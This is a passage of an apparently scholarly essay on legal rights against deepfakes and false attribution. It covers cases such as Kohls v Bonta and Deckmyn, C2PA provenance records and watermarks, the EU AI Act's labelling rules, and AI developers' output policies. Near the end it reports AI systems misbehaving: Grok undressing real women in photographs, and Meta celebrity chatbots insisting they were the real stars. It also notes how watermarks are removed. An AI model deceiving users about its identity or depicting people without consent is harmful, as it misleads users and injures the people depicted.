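Any right that helps a private person whose voice a stranger has cloned will also help ministers, film stars and billionaires, who can better afford to enforce it. They could use it to silence their critics, and this risk is the most serious objection to all the rights compared so far.

British journalists have raised this objection to a personality right. London Freelance's *So what is a 'personality right' and how could it go wrong?*, published by a branch of the National Union of Journalists, gives the example of a politician who suppresses a photograph of himself "emerging from a crack den at 3am". A general right in one's image, like the one Bosher proposes for Britain, would cover that photograph unless an exception applied, so the branch wants a strong exception for news. A right limited to misrepresentation would not cover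 the politician's photograph or Benabou's crowd photograph. The branch accepts that the NO FAKES Act also largely avoids the problem.

A politician could falsely claim that a real photograph is synthetic. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". A platform that receives such a complaint may find it easier to remove the picture than to investigate. London Freelance points out that no legal wording can entirely prevent hopeless lawsuits brought in bad faith to wear critics down.

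Even a claim that fails can do a lot of damage. Christopher Porco, a convicted murderer, sued over a television film about his crime, and a New York court at first barred the broadcast. Sheffner (2026), in *From Merchandise to Movies*, notes that a higher court overturned the order, but Porco's claim took eight years to fail. The video site Veoh defeated copyright claims but went bankrupt doing so (Travis 2013, *WIPO and the American Constitution*). Even a narrow right would therefore need a quick way to dismiss weak claims.

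### Historical drama and novels

Sheffner is a lawyer at the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American film studios, though he writes in his own name. In his view, American courts had settled by 2019 that people could not use publicity rights to censor films about themselves or demand payment for them. Since then, five states have passed laws on replicas that apply to films and songs as well as advertisements.

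These laws have exceptions for expressive uses, but Sheffner doubts that producers can rely on them. Tennessee's exceptions now apply only to the extent that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects the use, so a producer has to settle the constitutional question before knowing whether an exception applies. *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment* criticises an exemption that covers only replicas "necessary for and relevant to the primary expressive purpose of the work", because judges would have to act as art critics.

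Sheffner worries most about rights that last after death. One company, CMG Worldwide, lists about 270 clients, including Albert Einstein and Rosa Parks. He accepts that a state may have a compelling reason to stop replicas from taking living performers' work, but that reason does not apply to dead performers. He knew of no lawsuits under the new replica provisions when he wrote, so their effect on film-makers is still a prediction. His own association supports the NO FAKES Act, and most historical dramas cast actors instead of using replicas.

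Historical dramas regularly contain invented dialogue. The actress Olivia de Havilland sued over the 2017 television series *Feud*, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. She objected to an invented interview and to a line in which her character called her sister a "bitch", when de Havilland had actually called her a "dragon lady". A California appeals court rejected her claims in 2018. A right against false attribution should not apply to such scenes, because viewers know they are watching Zeta-Jones and most probably know that screenwriters make up dialogue. The right should apply if a producer put a replica of the young de Havilland into a fake old newsreel and released it as genuine.

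Novels show more clearly how much speech a right in one's public image can restrict. Klaus Mann based the main character of *Mephisto* (1936), an actor who makes his career under the Nazis, on his former brother-in-law, Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died, Gründgens's adopted son sued to stop a West German edition. The courts banned it under the right of personality, and in 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court let the ban stand on a tied vote. The son complained that the novel degraded his father, which is close to an integrity claim over a person and did not require anyone to believe that Gründgens had spoken the character's lines. By contrast, an American appeals court in 1994 rejected a claim by a former police officer who said the novel *Rush* was based on him.

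### Biography and paraphrase

A right against false attribution would leave most of a critical biography unaffected, because the biographer makes accusations in their own name. It would cover invented conversations in a book sold as fact, such as the children's biography of Warren Spahn. A biographer could easily comply by presenting the same episode as their own account of what probably happened.

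Journalists depend on paraphrase, which *Böll* permits as long as they present it as their own interpretation. They also need some protection when they honestly tidy up quotations. If every small change were actionable, a minister could harass a newspaper with legal claims over trivial edits. The material-change test from *Masson* would be a sensible threshold for this right too, even if claimants did not have to prove damage to their reputation.

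### Travis on performers' moral rights

A decade before the current laws on replicas, Travis raised a First Amendment objection to the Beijing Treaty, which lets performers object to changes that harm their reputation. He feared endless litigation over mashups (videos that recut existing clips to make a new point) and compared the treaty to "an anti-blasphemy law for actors and Hollywood". He also thought it unfair that actors would get this protection when American libel law makes it very hard for anyone in public life to complain about a derogatory portrayal.

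One of his examples is a video that mocks the alliance between George W. Bush and Tony Blair by setting it to "Endless Love", a duet by Lionel Richie and Diana Ross. Either singer might say that the joke damages the performance. The treaty's agreed statement sets a high threshold for such harm, but a singer with a good lawyer could still intimidate the video's creator. A right against false attribution would not help the singers or the politicians, since nobody thinks that Bush and Blair sang the duet.

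Travis also objects to some attribution rules. The treaty protects information that identifies a performance and its performer, and he argues that people could be liable for sharing clips when they should have known that someone had removed the credits. The Associated Press made a similar claim under American law against Shepard Fairey, who based his "Hope" poster of Barack Obama on one of its photographs. A duty to preserve credits can restrict an artist who has deceived nobody. The right against false attribution is less restrictive, because it only forbids using a name falsely.

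### *Deckmyn* and the unwelcome message

The leading European decision on parody is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014). In January 2011 Johan Deckmyn, a member of the far-right Flemish party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars at the city of Ghent's New Year reception. The cover imitated a 1961 cover from the Belgian comic series *Suske en Wiske*, in which a character in a white tunic throws coins to people trying to pick them up. On the calendar, the mayor of Ghent threw the coins, and the people picking them up were veiled or people of colour. The heirs of the comic's author, Willy Vandersteen, and other rights holders sued for copyright infringement, and Deckmyn relied on the parody exception.

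The court held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. It does not have to mock the work it imitates or mention its source. Nor do readers have to be able to reasonably attribute it to someone other than the original author. Benabou finds this paradoxical, because a parody works through its differences from the original, yet the court did not require the parodist to make sure the public notices them.

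A drawing that meets the definition of parody can still infringe copyright. National courts must strike a fair balance between the right holders' interests and the parodist's freedom of expression, considering all the circumstances. The EU court reasoned that if the calendar conveyed a discriminatory message, the right holders had, in principle, a legitimate interest in not having the comic associated with that message. It left the Belgian court to decide whether the calendar conveyed such a message and how to balance the interests.

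People see humour differently depending on their age, religion, ideology and background, which makes the parody test hard for judges to apply, as Voorhoof and Hoedt-Rasmussen (2014) point out in *Case Law, Luxembourg, Deckmyn v Vandersteen*. *The concept of parody and the legitimate interests of parodists*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, suggests that the "legitimate interest" will become a new subject of dispute. Benabou asks whether it might extend to messages that are lawful but contrary to the artist's intentions.

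This interest does not depend on deception, so the Vandersteens could rely on it even if everyone at the reception knew that the party had made the drawing. Extending it to people would be far more dangerous, because every politician would prefer not to be associated with greed or incompetence. The calendar attacked the mayor, and a similar right in his own image might have let him stop it.

### *Kohls v Bonta* and the California election law

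In 2024 California passed AB 2839 to restrict election deepfakes. The law covered audio and video intentionally created or altered so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Among other things, it prohibited such content if it showed candidates doing or saying things they had not done or said and was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label.

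Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", challenged the law, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert joined him. Kohls had made a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". On 29 August 2025 Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for them in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But a state that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means, and he found that California had not done so.

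The law treated viewpoints differently by punishing deceptive videos that could harm a candidate but not those that could help one. It also treated speakers differently, because candidates could publish labelled deepfakes of themselves but others could publish them only as satire. Anyone who received a video could sue without proving actual harm, so the law went well beyond defamation and fraud. Mendez suggested narrower options, such as letting only candidates who had been harmed sue, or prohibiting false information about when and where to vote. He also preferred fact-checking and counter-speech.

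Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel others, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her. California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. The required label could fill the whole screen, and Mendez concluded that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

The order stops California from enforcing the law against the three plaintiffs. Earlier that month Mendez had also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The state appealed in September 2025. *Kohls v. Bonta*, from HLLI, a law firm that opposes such laws, describes briefs on AB 2655 filed up to March 2026.

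A right against false attribution would avoid some of these defects. Only the person falsely depicted could sue, and the right would cover flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, so the law would not favour a viewpoint. Its main advantage for someone like the misquoted economist is that it needs no proof of harm, but this is a weakness in the United States. In *United States v Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, holding that even knowing falsehoods can be protected speech.

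People who defend a right against misrepresentation often reply that speech deserves least protection when it deceives its audience. Under *Alvarez*, deception alone is not enough to remove protection, and the government usually has to show harm or some gain to the speaker. The justices distinguished laws against impersonating government officials, which gives some support for treating speech in another person's name as different from a lie about that person, though those laws protect the government more than the individual. German law supports the reply more strongly, since *Böll* excludes misquotation from the protection of free opinion altogether.

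### Satire that some viewers believe

Defenders can also reply that a right against false attribution leaves critics free to say the same thing in their own name. Kohls, for example, could have said that he thought Harris was a diversity hire. This reply works for a campaign speech but is weak for satire, where the joke often depends on imitation.

Such a right would still permit most imitation. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe, in his own words, having sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take the advertisement as fact, and in 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected his claim for emotional distress. The magazine did not attribute the words to Falwell if no reasonable reader would believe that he said them.

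Realistic satire is a harder case. Kohls called his Harris video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without that description, and California argued that a voter could have thought it was real. In an audience of millions, some people will believe almost anything, so a right that applied whenever anybody was fooled would prohibit a lot of good satire. The British single-meaning rule is more lenient, because a court can go by how most viewers understand a video.

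Mendez read AB 2839 as covering a video that appeared authentic in some respect, which a good voice clone always does. A right against false attribution should instead apply only if viewers believe that Harris said those words, because someone who finds the voice convincing may still realise that no candidate would describe herself that way.

A satirist may need to include a notice when the joke is not obvious. Lightman let the *Evening Standard* continue its Alan Clark parody on much the same condition. French criminal law, as Benabou describes it, allows people to publish a synthetic likeness without consent if its artificial origin is obvious or expressly stated. Obvious parody therefore needs no label in France, whereas AB 2839 required one for all satire within its scope. A notice would still weaken deadpan satire, which often works by leaving the audience unsure for a while. If someone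 removes the notice before sharing the video, that person, not the satirist, should be responsible for the resulting confusion.

### What counts as an attribution

A right against false attribution handles satire and fiction better than a property-style right does. A property right covers every recognisable replica unless the film-maker or satirist qualifies for an exception. Cullinan (2025) argues that a publicity claim against a novel, a docudrama or a home-made TikTok restricts speech because of its content, so courts should examine it as strictly as Mendez examined AB 2839. A false attribution claimant first has to show that the audience would believe the words or performance were genuine, so obvious fiction is outside the right from the start. That should make weak claims cheaper to defeat. An integrity right in a person's image has no such requirement, as *Mephisto* shows.

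The advantage shrinks as the definition of "attribution" gets wider. On a narrow definition, the right covers words or performances presented as the person's own, for example by quotation marks, a byline or an apparent recording. In *Eppler*, the German court was willing to go further and protect Eppler against claims about what he had said even when they were not in quotation marks. Under that rule, politicians have to be careful when summarising their opponents' views, and many summaries in a heated campaign are at least a little unfair.

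A still wider definition would cover false claims about what a person has *done*. A minister could then treat a biography's claim that he took a bribe as a false attribution, and sue without meeting defamation law's requirements about harm or fault. Journalists fear that powerful people would use the right this way. It is better to leave written accusations to defamation law and apply the new right only when someone fabricates apparent evidence, such as a quotation, a document or a recording. The right would then cover a synthetic video of the minister taking the money but not a written statement that he took it.

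Implied approval causes a similar problem. Viewers of a film that uses a replica of a dead star may assume that the family agreed to it. If that assumption were enough to establish false attribution, the right would work much like a property right in the star's face, because producers could avoid the risk only by buying a licence or adding a disclaimer.

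## Provenance labels and false attribution

A provenance label is a visible notice or machine-readable record of how, and by whom, a piece of content was made. The notice a satirist adds to a realistic video is a simple example. European law now requires labels on much synthetic content, and software adds many of them automatically. Most labels describe only how a file was made, not whether the person shown in it ever said the words.

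### Signed records

The main technical standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. It works in four steps:

1. The program that makes or edits a file writes a list of statements about it, for instance that a generative model produced the image.
2. The program computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
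3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret cryptographic key and attaches a certificate that shows whose key it is.
4. Anyone who wants to check the file recomputes the hash and tests the signature against the certificate. If someone has changed the image or the statements, the test fails.

If the next program also supports the standard, it adds its own record and refers to the earlier one, so the file builds up a history.

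A valid provenance record proves that the holder of the signing key made the statements in it about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. If someone points a C2PA camera at a screen showing a deepfake, the camera will correctly certify a real photograph of the screen.

Signed records are also easy to lose because they are stored in the file's metadata, not in the picture. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and some apps discard metadata when users upload a file. People therefore can't tell from a missing record alone whether a picture is genuine.

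### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. For images and sound, one neural network makes changes too small for people to notice, and a second network learns to find them. A screenshot may keep the pattern, since it copies the pixels.

A text watermark changes how the model picks its words. In a simple version, a secret key marks a random half of the possible next tokens as "favoured" at each step, and the model picks favoured tokens somewhat more often. A detector with the key then counts them. If the model picks favoured tokens 70% of the time, a 200-token text will contain about 140 of them, compared with about 100 in unmarked text. Unmarked text would reach 140 less than once in ten million times. A 12-token quotation will contain about eight, but unmarked text reaches eight or more about one time in five. A watermark can therefore identify a machine-written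 essay but not an invented quotation one sentence long, and most fabricated quotations are that short.

A detected watermark shows only that a particular company's system produced or altered the content. Cropping, resizing or converting a file can damage the watermark (DLA Piper, *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency*, 2026), and paraphrasing removes most text watermarks. People who run an open model on their own computers can usually switch its watermark off.

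### Identity assertions

The signature on a C2PA record often belongs to a software company or camera maker, so it identifies the tool and not the person using it. The record may include an "author" field, but whoever fills it in can type any name. A forger could use the field to attribute a poem to Byron, as Johnston did in his advertisements.

The Creator Assertions Working Group, which writes extensions to C2PA, has designed a stronger method called an identity assertion. The person uses their own credential to add a second signature, which covers selected statements in the record and the hash of the content. If someone moves the signature to a different file, the check fails. The credential can be the person's own certificate, or an intermediary can check an identity document or confirm that the person controls a certain social media account, and then sign a statement confirming this.

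An identity assertion lets a named person vouch for a text or recording in a way that others cannot easily imitate. A politician who signed all her speeches would give journalists a quick way to check a suspicious clip. But the assertion shows only that she stands behind the file, and she could sign a synthetic video of a speech she never gave. She also cannot use it to disown files she has never seen. As long as most people sign nothing, viewers cannot infer much from an unsigned clip, and a private person whose voice a stranger has cloned has probably never signed a recording.

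### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer generative systems, to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable way. Deployers, who use such systems professionally, must visibly disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was machine-written.

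The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "deepfake" broadly. The image, sound or video must resemble a person, object, place or event and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The subject need not be a real individual, as long as it could plausibly exist, and the deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. Content can also qualify if it would mislead children, elderly people or others in the foreseeable audience who know little about AI. On this point Article 50 is closer to passing off, which protects a deceived minority, than to the single-meaning test that British courts apply to false attribution.

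The duty to label applies whether or not the person depicted objects, unlike most of the rights compared earlier. Even though the politician approved her synthetic speech, her campaign would have to tell European voters that the video is artificial. A record company that releases a new song in a dead singer's synthetic voice would also have to disclose that it is artificial. But someone who clones a neighbour's voice in a purely personal, non-professional capacity is not a deployer and has no duty to label the recording.

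The rule on text does little about fabricated quotations. According to the guidelines, a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who requested it is not published, so the answer that attributed an invented quotation to the economist needs no visible label. A publisher is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission regards fact-checking as the minimum for such a review, and a grammar check is not enough. An article with unchecked, AI-supplied quotations, like the one in Ars Technica, would probably now need a label in the EU, but the label would not show which quotations were false.

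Deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works still need a disclosure, but it must not spoil the work. DLA Piper suggests end credits or exhibition notes. The Commission's examples of such works include a film with a replica of a dead actor and a humorous image of a politician that criticises his policies. If the audience might not recognise the content as satire, the ordinary rule applies. This is more flexible than the California law that Judge Mendez struck down, but deadpan satire must still carry a prominent label. Deployers covered by the lighter rule must still respect other people's rights.

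Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Providers that follow it use both signed metadata and a watermark for most content, because no single technique is reliable enough. One layer is enough for plain text, which cannot carry metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that the code does not name C2PA but that no other technology fits the code's description of signed metadata.

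Providers who sign the code must also let people check content for their marks, generally free of charge. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector separately, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make the detectors work together. The code offers deployers an optional EU icon with the letters "AI". The law firm Philip Lee describes one variant for fully generated content and another for partly modified content, but neither gives information about consent. Long videos should repeat the label, which addresses the *Gilliam* judges' concern about viewers who tuned in late.

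The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and xAI, the maker of Grok, were not on the list. They must still comply with Article 50, but they have to show compliance another way.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, now past, to add machine-readable marks. Deployers never had an extension for visible labels. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, but older machine-written text does if a deployer publishes it after that date. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A misrepresented person can complain to the authorities, but a fine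 would not compensate them.

From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems intended to make intimate images of real people without their consent, as well as professional use of AI for that purpose. The EU did not consider a label sufficient for such images. More generally, under the guidelines, labelling a deepfake does not make it lawful, and laws protecting a person's image and voice still apply.

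### The French and Italian offences

In French criminal law, a label can determine whether publishing a deepfake is an offence. Article 226-8 of the Penal Code originally punished people for publishing a montage of someone's words or image without consent. In 2024 Parliament extended it to algorithm-generated visual or sound content that represents a person's image or words. The offence does not apply if the artificial origin is obvious or the publisher expressly mentions it. The basic penalty is up to a year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros.

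Benabou explains that Italy's Article 612-quater, which took effect in October 2025, applies only if the offender causes the person "unjust harm" by sharing AI-falsified images, video or voices without consent. The material must also be capable of misleading people about its authenticity. The penalty is one to five years in prison, and prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim.

Suppose someone publishes a damaging fake video of a politician with a two-second notice in small type that it is artificial. In France, the publisher can argue that they expressly mentioned the artificial origin, and the court would have to decide whether such a brief notice counts. An Italian court would ask whether the video could still mislead viewers, and it probably could. The Italian test is better here because it depends on the effect on the audience.

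The result is different if someone uses an economist's cloned voice for a mild remark about interest rates and doesn't label it. In France this could be an offence even if the economist suffered no damage. In Italy the economist would have to show unjust harm, which is difficult when the remark is harmless.

The French and Italian offences do not apply if the person depicted consented, so they do not protect the public from a deceptive video that the person approved. They also do not cover an invented quotation in a written article, because the French extension covers only visual and sound content and the Italian offence covers only images, video and voices. France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes, in Article 226-8-1, to which a disclaimer is no defence.

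### Three labels on one clip

Suppose a synthetic clip shows a real central bank governor saying she expects interest rates to rise in the spring. She never said this, and nobody asked her permission. Somebody publishes the clip three times with different labels.

The first label reads "AI-generated". Viewers who read it know that the clip is not a recording, but the label does not correct the false attribution. AI clips often present things that people really said, as in Paxton's advertisement about Talarico, or translate them, as in Beckham's malaria campaign. Viewers could therefore reasonably conclude that the governor made the forecast somewhere else and that the software only illustrated it.

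The second label, "AI-generated with the speaker's approval", resolves neither complaint in this example. It discloses that the clip is synthetic but adds the false claim that the governor has adopted the forecast as her own, so she would be better off with the first label. If she had approved the clip and its wording, the label would be accurate and she would have no complaint. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether anyone can verify it. An identity assertion from the governor would be good evidence of her approval, while a typed caption is only the publisher's claim.

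Legally genuine approval can also mislead, because a fake may be authorised under an old, broad licence. A better label would show who approved the clip and whether they approved these particular words.

The third label, "the speaker did not say this", directly corrects the false attribution. It doesn't explain how somebody made the clip, so a viewer might suspect an impersonator or edited footage, but that matters much less to the governor than being credited with the forecast. The label must still be prominent, since naming the real writer was not enough in *Clark v Associated Newspapers*.

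A company that runs a video generator can add the first label automatically because it knows its software made the clip. It usually cannot add the third, because the user supplies the script and the company does not know whether the governor ever said those words. The publisher may know, and the governor does. Article 50 therefore requires the label that is easiest to automate and leaves the denial to people who may not want to make it.

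A combined label could state that the clip is AI-generated and that the governor neither said the words nor approved the clip. Viewers who read and believed the label would have no false beliefs left about the clip. The governor could still object to the use of her face and voice, as the actor in the labelled scene does.

Labels can also create confusion about authorship. In his Lund University master's thesis, *Verifying Human Works*, Demetriades (2026) suggests that EU law could prevent AI marks from being confused with an author's own mark, and he considers a symbol for human-made works. The first proposal would be useful against captions such as "made with AI by Jane Friedman", which would disclose the use of AI but falsely credit her as the author.

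### Experiments on labelled deepfakes

Labels could fail even if their wording were perfect. Clark and Lewandowsky's *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake video of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Many participants who had been warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt. This was true even of participants who said they believed the warning. The sample sizes were 175, 275 and 223, according to a vendor's summary of the research, OwnYourAI's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

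The set-up probably made the video more influential than it would be for a well-known person. *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of Clark and Lewandowsky's paper, describes the one-minute clip from the first two experiments, in which a fictional local politician talks in a bar with a glass of wine in his hand. Participants had no earlier opinion of him and little else to judge him by. Some may also have reasoned that nobody would fake a confession without some basis, a poor inference that someone could make even if they understood the label.

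The experiments measured judgements of guilt, which are different from beliefs about who spoke. A viewer can accept that the politician never confessed and still think he is probably corrupt, so the warning can correct the false attribution without repairing his reputation.

Another experiment found a similar difference between beliefs and feelings. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, fact-checks made participants even less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not reverse the damage to the politicians' reputations. This fits O'Connor's remark about footage that viewers know is synthetic. General media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, which is reassuring for most politicians, but they could still affect votes if the clip appears just before an election.

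General warnings also do little to help people identify fakes themselves. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) reports a British study in which participants had to pick the deepfake out of five videos. Only 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A label on the specific clip is better than advice to be careful.

Other findings are more favourable to labels. Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments in which 4,976 American and British participants rated news headlines. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, but the label "false" had an effect about three times as large. Participants correctly did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "untrue". The experiments used written headlines, not videos, but the difference supports the distinction between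 the first and third labels on the governor's clip.

In the same experiments, the AI label also reduced trust in true headlines. A singer such as Randy Travis could lose some credibility by disclosing that he uses a voice clone.

The evidence supports labels as a partial remedy for the harm of a deepfake, particularly against false beliefs about what a person said. A specific denial that the person said the words should work better than a statement that the video is AI-generated, but neither can be relied on to undo the impression that a vivid video leaves. Someone shown in a deepfake confessing to a crime therefore has good reason to want the video removed as well as labelled.

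Labels on some items can also make unlabelled ones more believable. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) showed 1,568 people a mixture of true and false headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, people considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people considered sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without one. If viewers come to expect a label on every deepfake, a person shown in an unlabelled fake could be worse off than if there were no labels at all. The people who make the most harmful fakes are also the least likely to label them.

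## Rules for what models may output about real people

Developers can act before any label is applied, because they decide what their models will generate. Their published output policies mainly take two forms. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. A document such as OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the model should behave. When a chatbot invents a quotation in answer to an ordinary question about an economist, the user has broken no usage policy, so only rules on the model's behaviour can help the economist.

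### What triggers each rule

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule applies only when both conditions hold. The actor's labelled scene would not break it because the label prevents confusion. The politician's synthetic speech would not break it because she approved the speech, though OpenAI's separate bans on deceit and political campaigning would probably rule it out. The policies also prohibit defamation and impersonation.

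OpenAI's Model Spec has changed more in wording than in substance. The October 2025 version listed "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among a model's possible errors, next to wrong medication dosages, and told the model to support personal data with citations where possible (OpenAI, 2025). The version of 29 October 2026 starts from five values, including honesty, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A mild invented quotation violates that value even if it damages nobody. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

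Models may also not fully follow their specification. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI measured compliance, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 prohibits impersonating real entities to attribute content falsely or mislead people about its origin. Anthropic also publishes system prompts, the instructions it places before each conversation. In one of those collected in *System Prompts*, it tells its model Claude to avoid "persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". This is very close to a rule against false attribution, and it requires no proof of harm. But it covers only public figures and persuasive writing, so it would miss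 an invented quotation in a factual answer about a little-known economist. In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures, which would exclude much satire.

Published prompts don't show everything a model has been told. The programmer Simon Willison questioned Claude about its September 2026 instructions and concluded that Anthropic had left important parts unpublished, including blocks it adds for particular tools.

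Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, forbids impersonating anyone, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure and with intent to deceive. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

Meta's policy for its Llama models lists impersonation without consent or legal right as a form of deception, alongside defamation and fake reviews. Anyone can download Llama and run it privately, so Meta has little chance of noticing a breach.

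In January 2025 xAI told users not to violate a person's privacy or right of publicity, and not to depict real people pornographically. The right of publicity differs between American states, so what the rule forbids does too. Around the new year of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok undressed real women in photographs at the request of X users, despite the ban on pornographic depictions. The company blocked such edits in January 2026, after an international outcry.

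ElevenLabs prohibits cloning a voice without consent or another legal right, and it blocks some voices altogether, including those of certain election candidates. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services. Four of them, including ElevenLabs, only required the researchers to declare that they had the right to clone a voice before letting them clone it from a recording.

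Sorting these rules by what triggers them shows which of the six test cases each kind of rule misses.

| Trigger | Rules that use it | Test case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of consent | ElevenLabs on cloned voices | The politician's approved speech |
| Deception | Google on undisclosed impersonation; Anthropic on invented quotations | The actor's labelled scene |
| Lack of consent and deception together | OpenAI on likeness; Meta on impersonation | Both of the above |
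| Reputational harm | OpenAI and Meta on defamation | The economist's mild quotation |
| Commercial use | xAI on the right of publicity, in states that require such a use | The private person's cloned voice |

### Sora 2

OpenAI tried a stricter consent rule with Sora 2, a video model that it released with a social app on 30 September 2025. Users could record their face and voice as a "cameo" and choose who could put them in videos. The app was supposed to refuse to depict living public figures who had not made a cameo, but it allowed historical figures, which in practice meant famous people who had died.

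The filter for living people did not block every video. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the union's president, Sean Astin, warned of "massive misappropriation" of actors' identities. Talent agencies had already objected, and United Talent Agency demanded consent, credit and compensation. An actor quoted by MPR News (2025) was more concerned about control, and would have hated to see her image in a performance she had neither permitted nor given. A licence fee would do much more to meet the agency's demand for compensation than to address her concern.

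OpenAI had no filter for depictions of dead people. Users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his daughter Bernice asked people on social media to stop. On 16 October OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request, but it did not ban depictions of historical figures altogether. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*, the company said there were "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict them, but accepted that estates should have a say.

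MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and the agencies on 20 October. OpenAI promised that all artists, performers and individuals would have "the right to determine how and whether they can be simulated". This promise goes further than OpenAI's usage policies because it also covers videos that nobody could mistake for real recordings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* noted that the company did not explain what it would change.

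After Cameo, a company that sells personal videos from celebrities, obtained a court order over the name, OpenAI renamed Sora's cameos "characters". By March 2026 users could also upload photographs of other people if they attested that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. People who had made a character could still revoke access to it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* that OpenAI kept image and audio search tools for tracing videos back to Sora.

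Recording a character was much stronger evidence of consent than an attestation, because it showed that the person was present and willing. An attestation was only the uploader's word, like the declarations that Consumer Reports found at voice-cloning companies, so a stranger who wanted to misuse a private person's photograph could lie.

On 24 March 2026, the day Mitchell's article appeared, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app's last day would be 26 April, and developers would lose access to the video models in September. The consent system therefore lasted about seven months.

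A company's rules for its own model do not bind other companies' models. *As Digital Replicas Improve, Legal Issues Grow* (Rosenfeld and Chamusco, 2026) recounts how the film-maker Ruairi Robinson produced a video of a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt in February 2026 with a two-line prompt to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. SAG-AFTRA condemned ByteDance four months after reaching an agreement with the first company it had condemned.

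### Chatbots that claim to be a real person

A chatbot that plays a real person can deceive users in a way a video cannot, by answering yes when they ask whether it is real. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms hosted flirtatious chatbots that used the names and faces of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez without their permission. Users had made many of the bots with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. In Reuters' tests, the bots often insisted they were the real actors and singers.

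A Meta spokesman said the company prohibited direct impersonation but allowed celebrity characters labelled as parodies. Some of the bots had no such label, and Meta deleted about a dozen shortly before the article appeared. Even a correct label would have been a poor defence. When a bot says it really is Taylor Swift, a "parody" tag is even less likely to correct the false impression than the small print was in the Alan Clark case.

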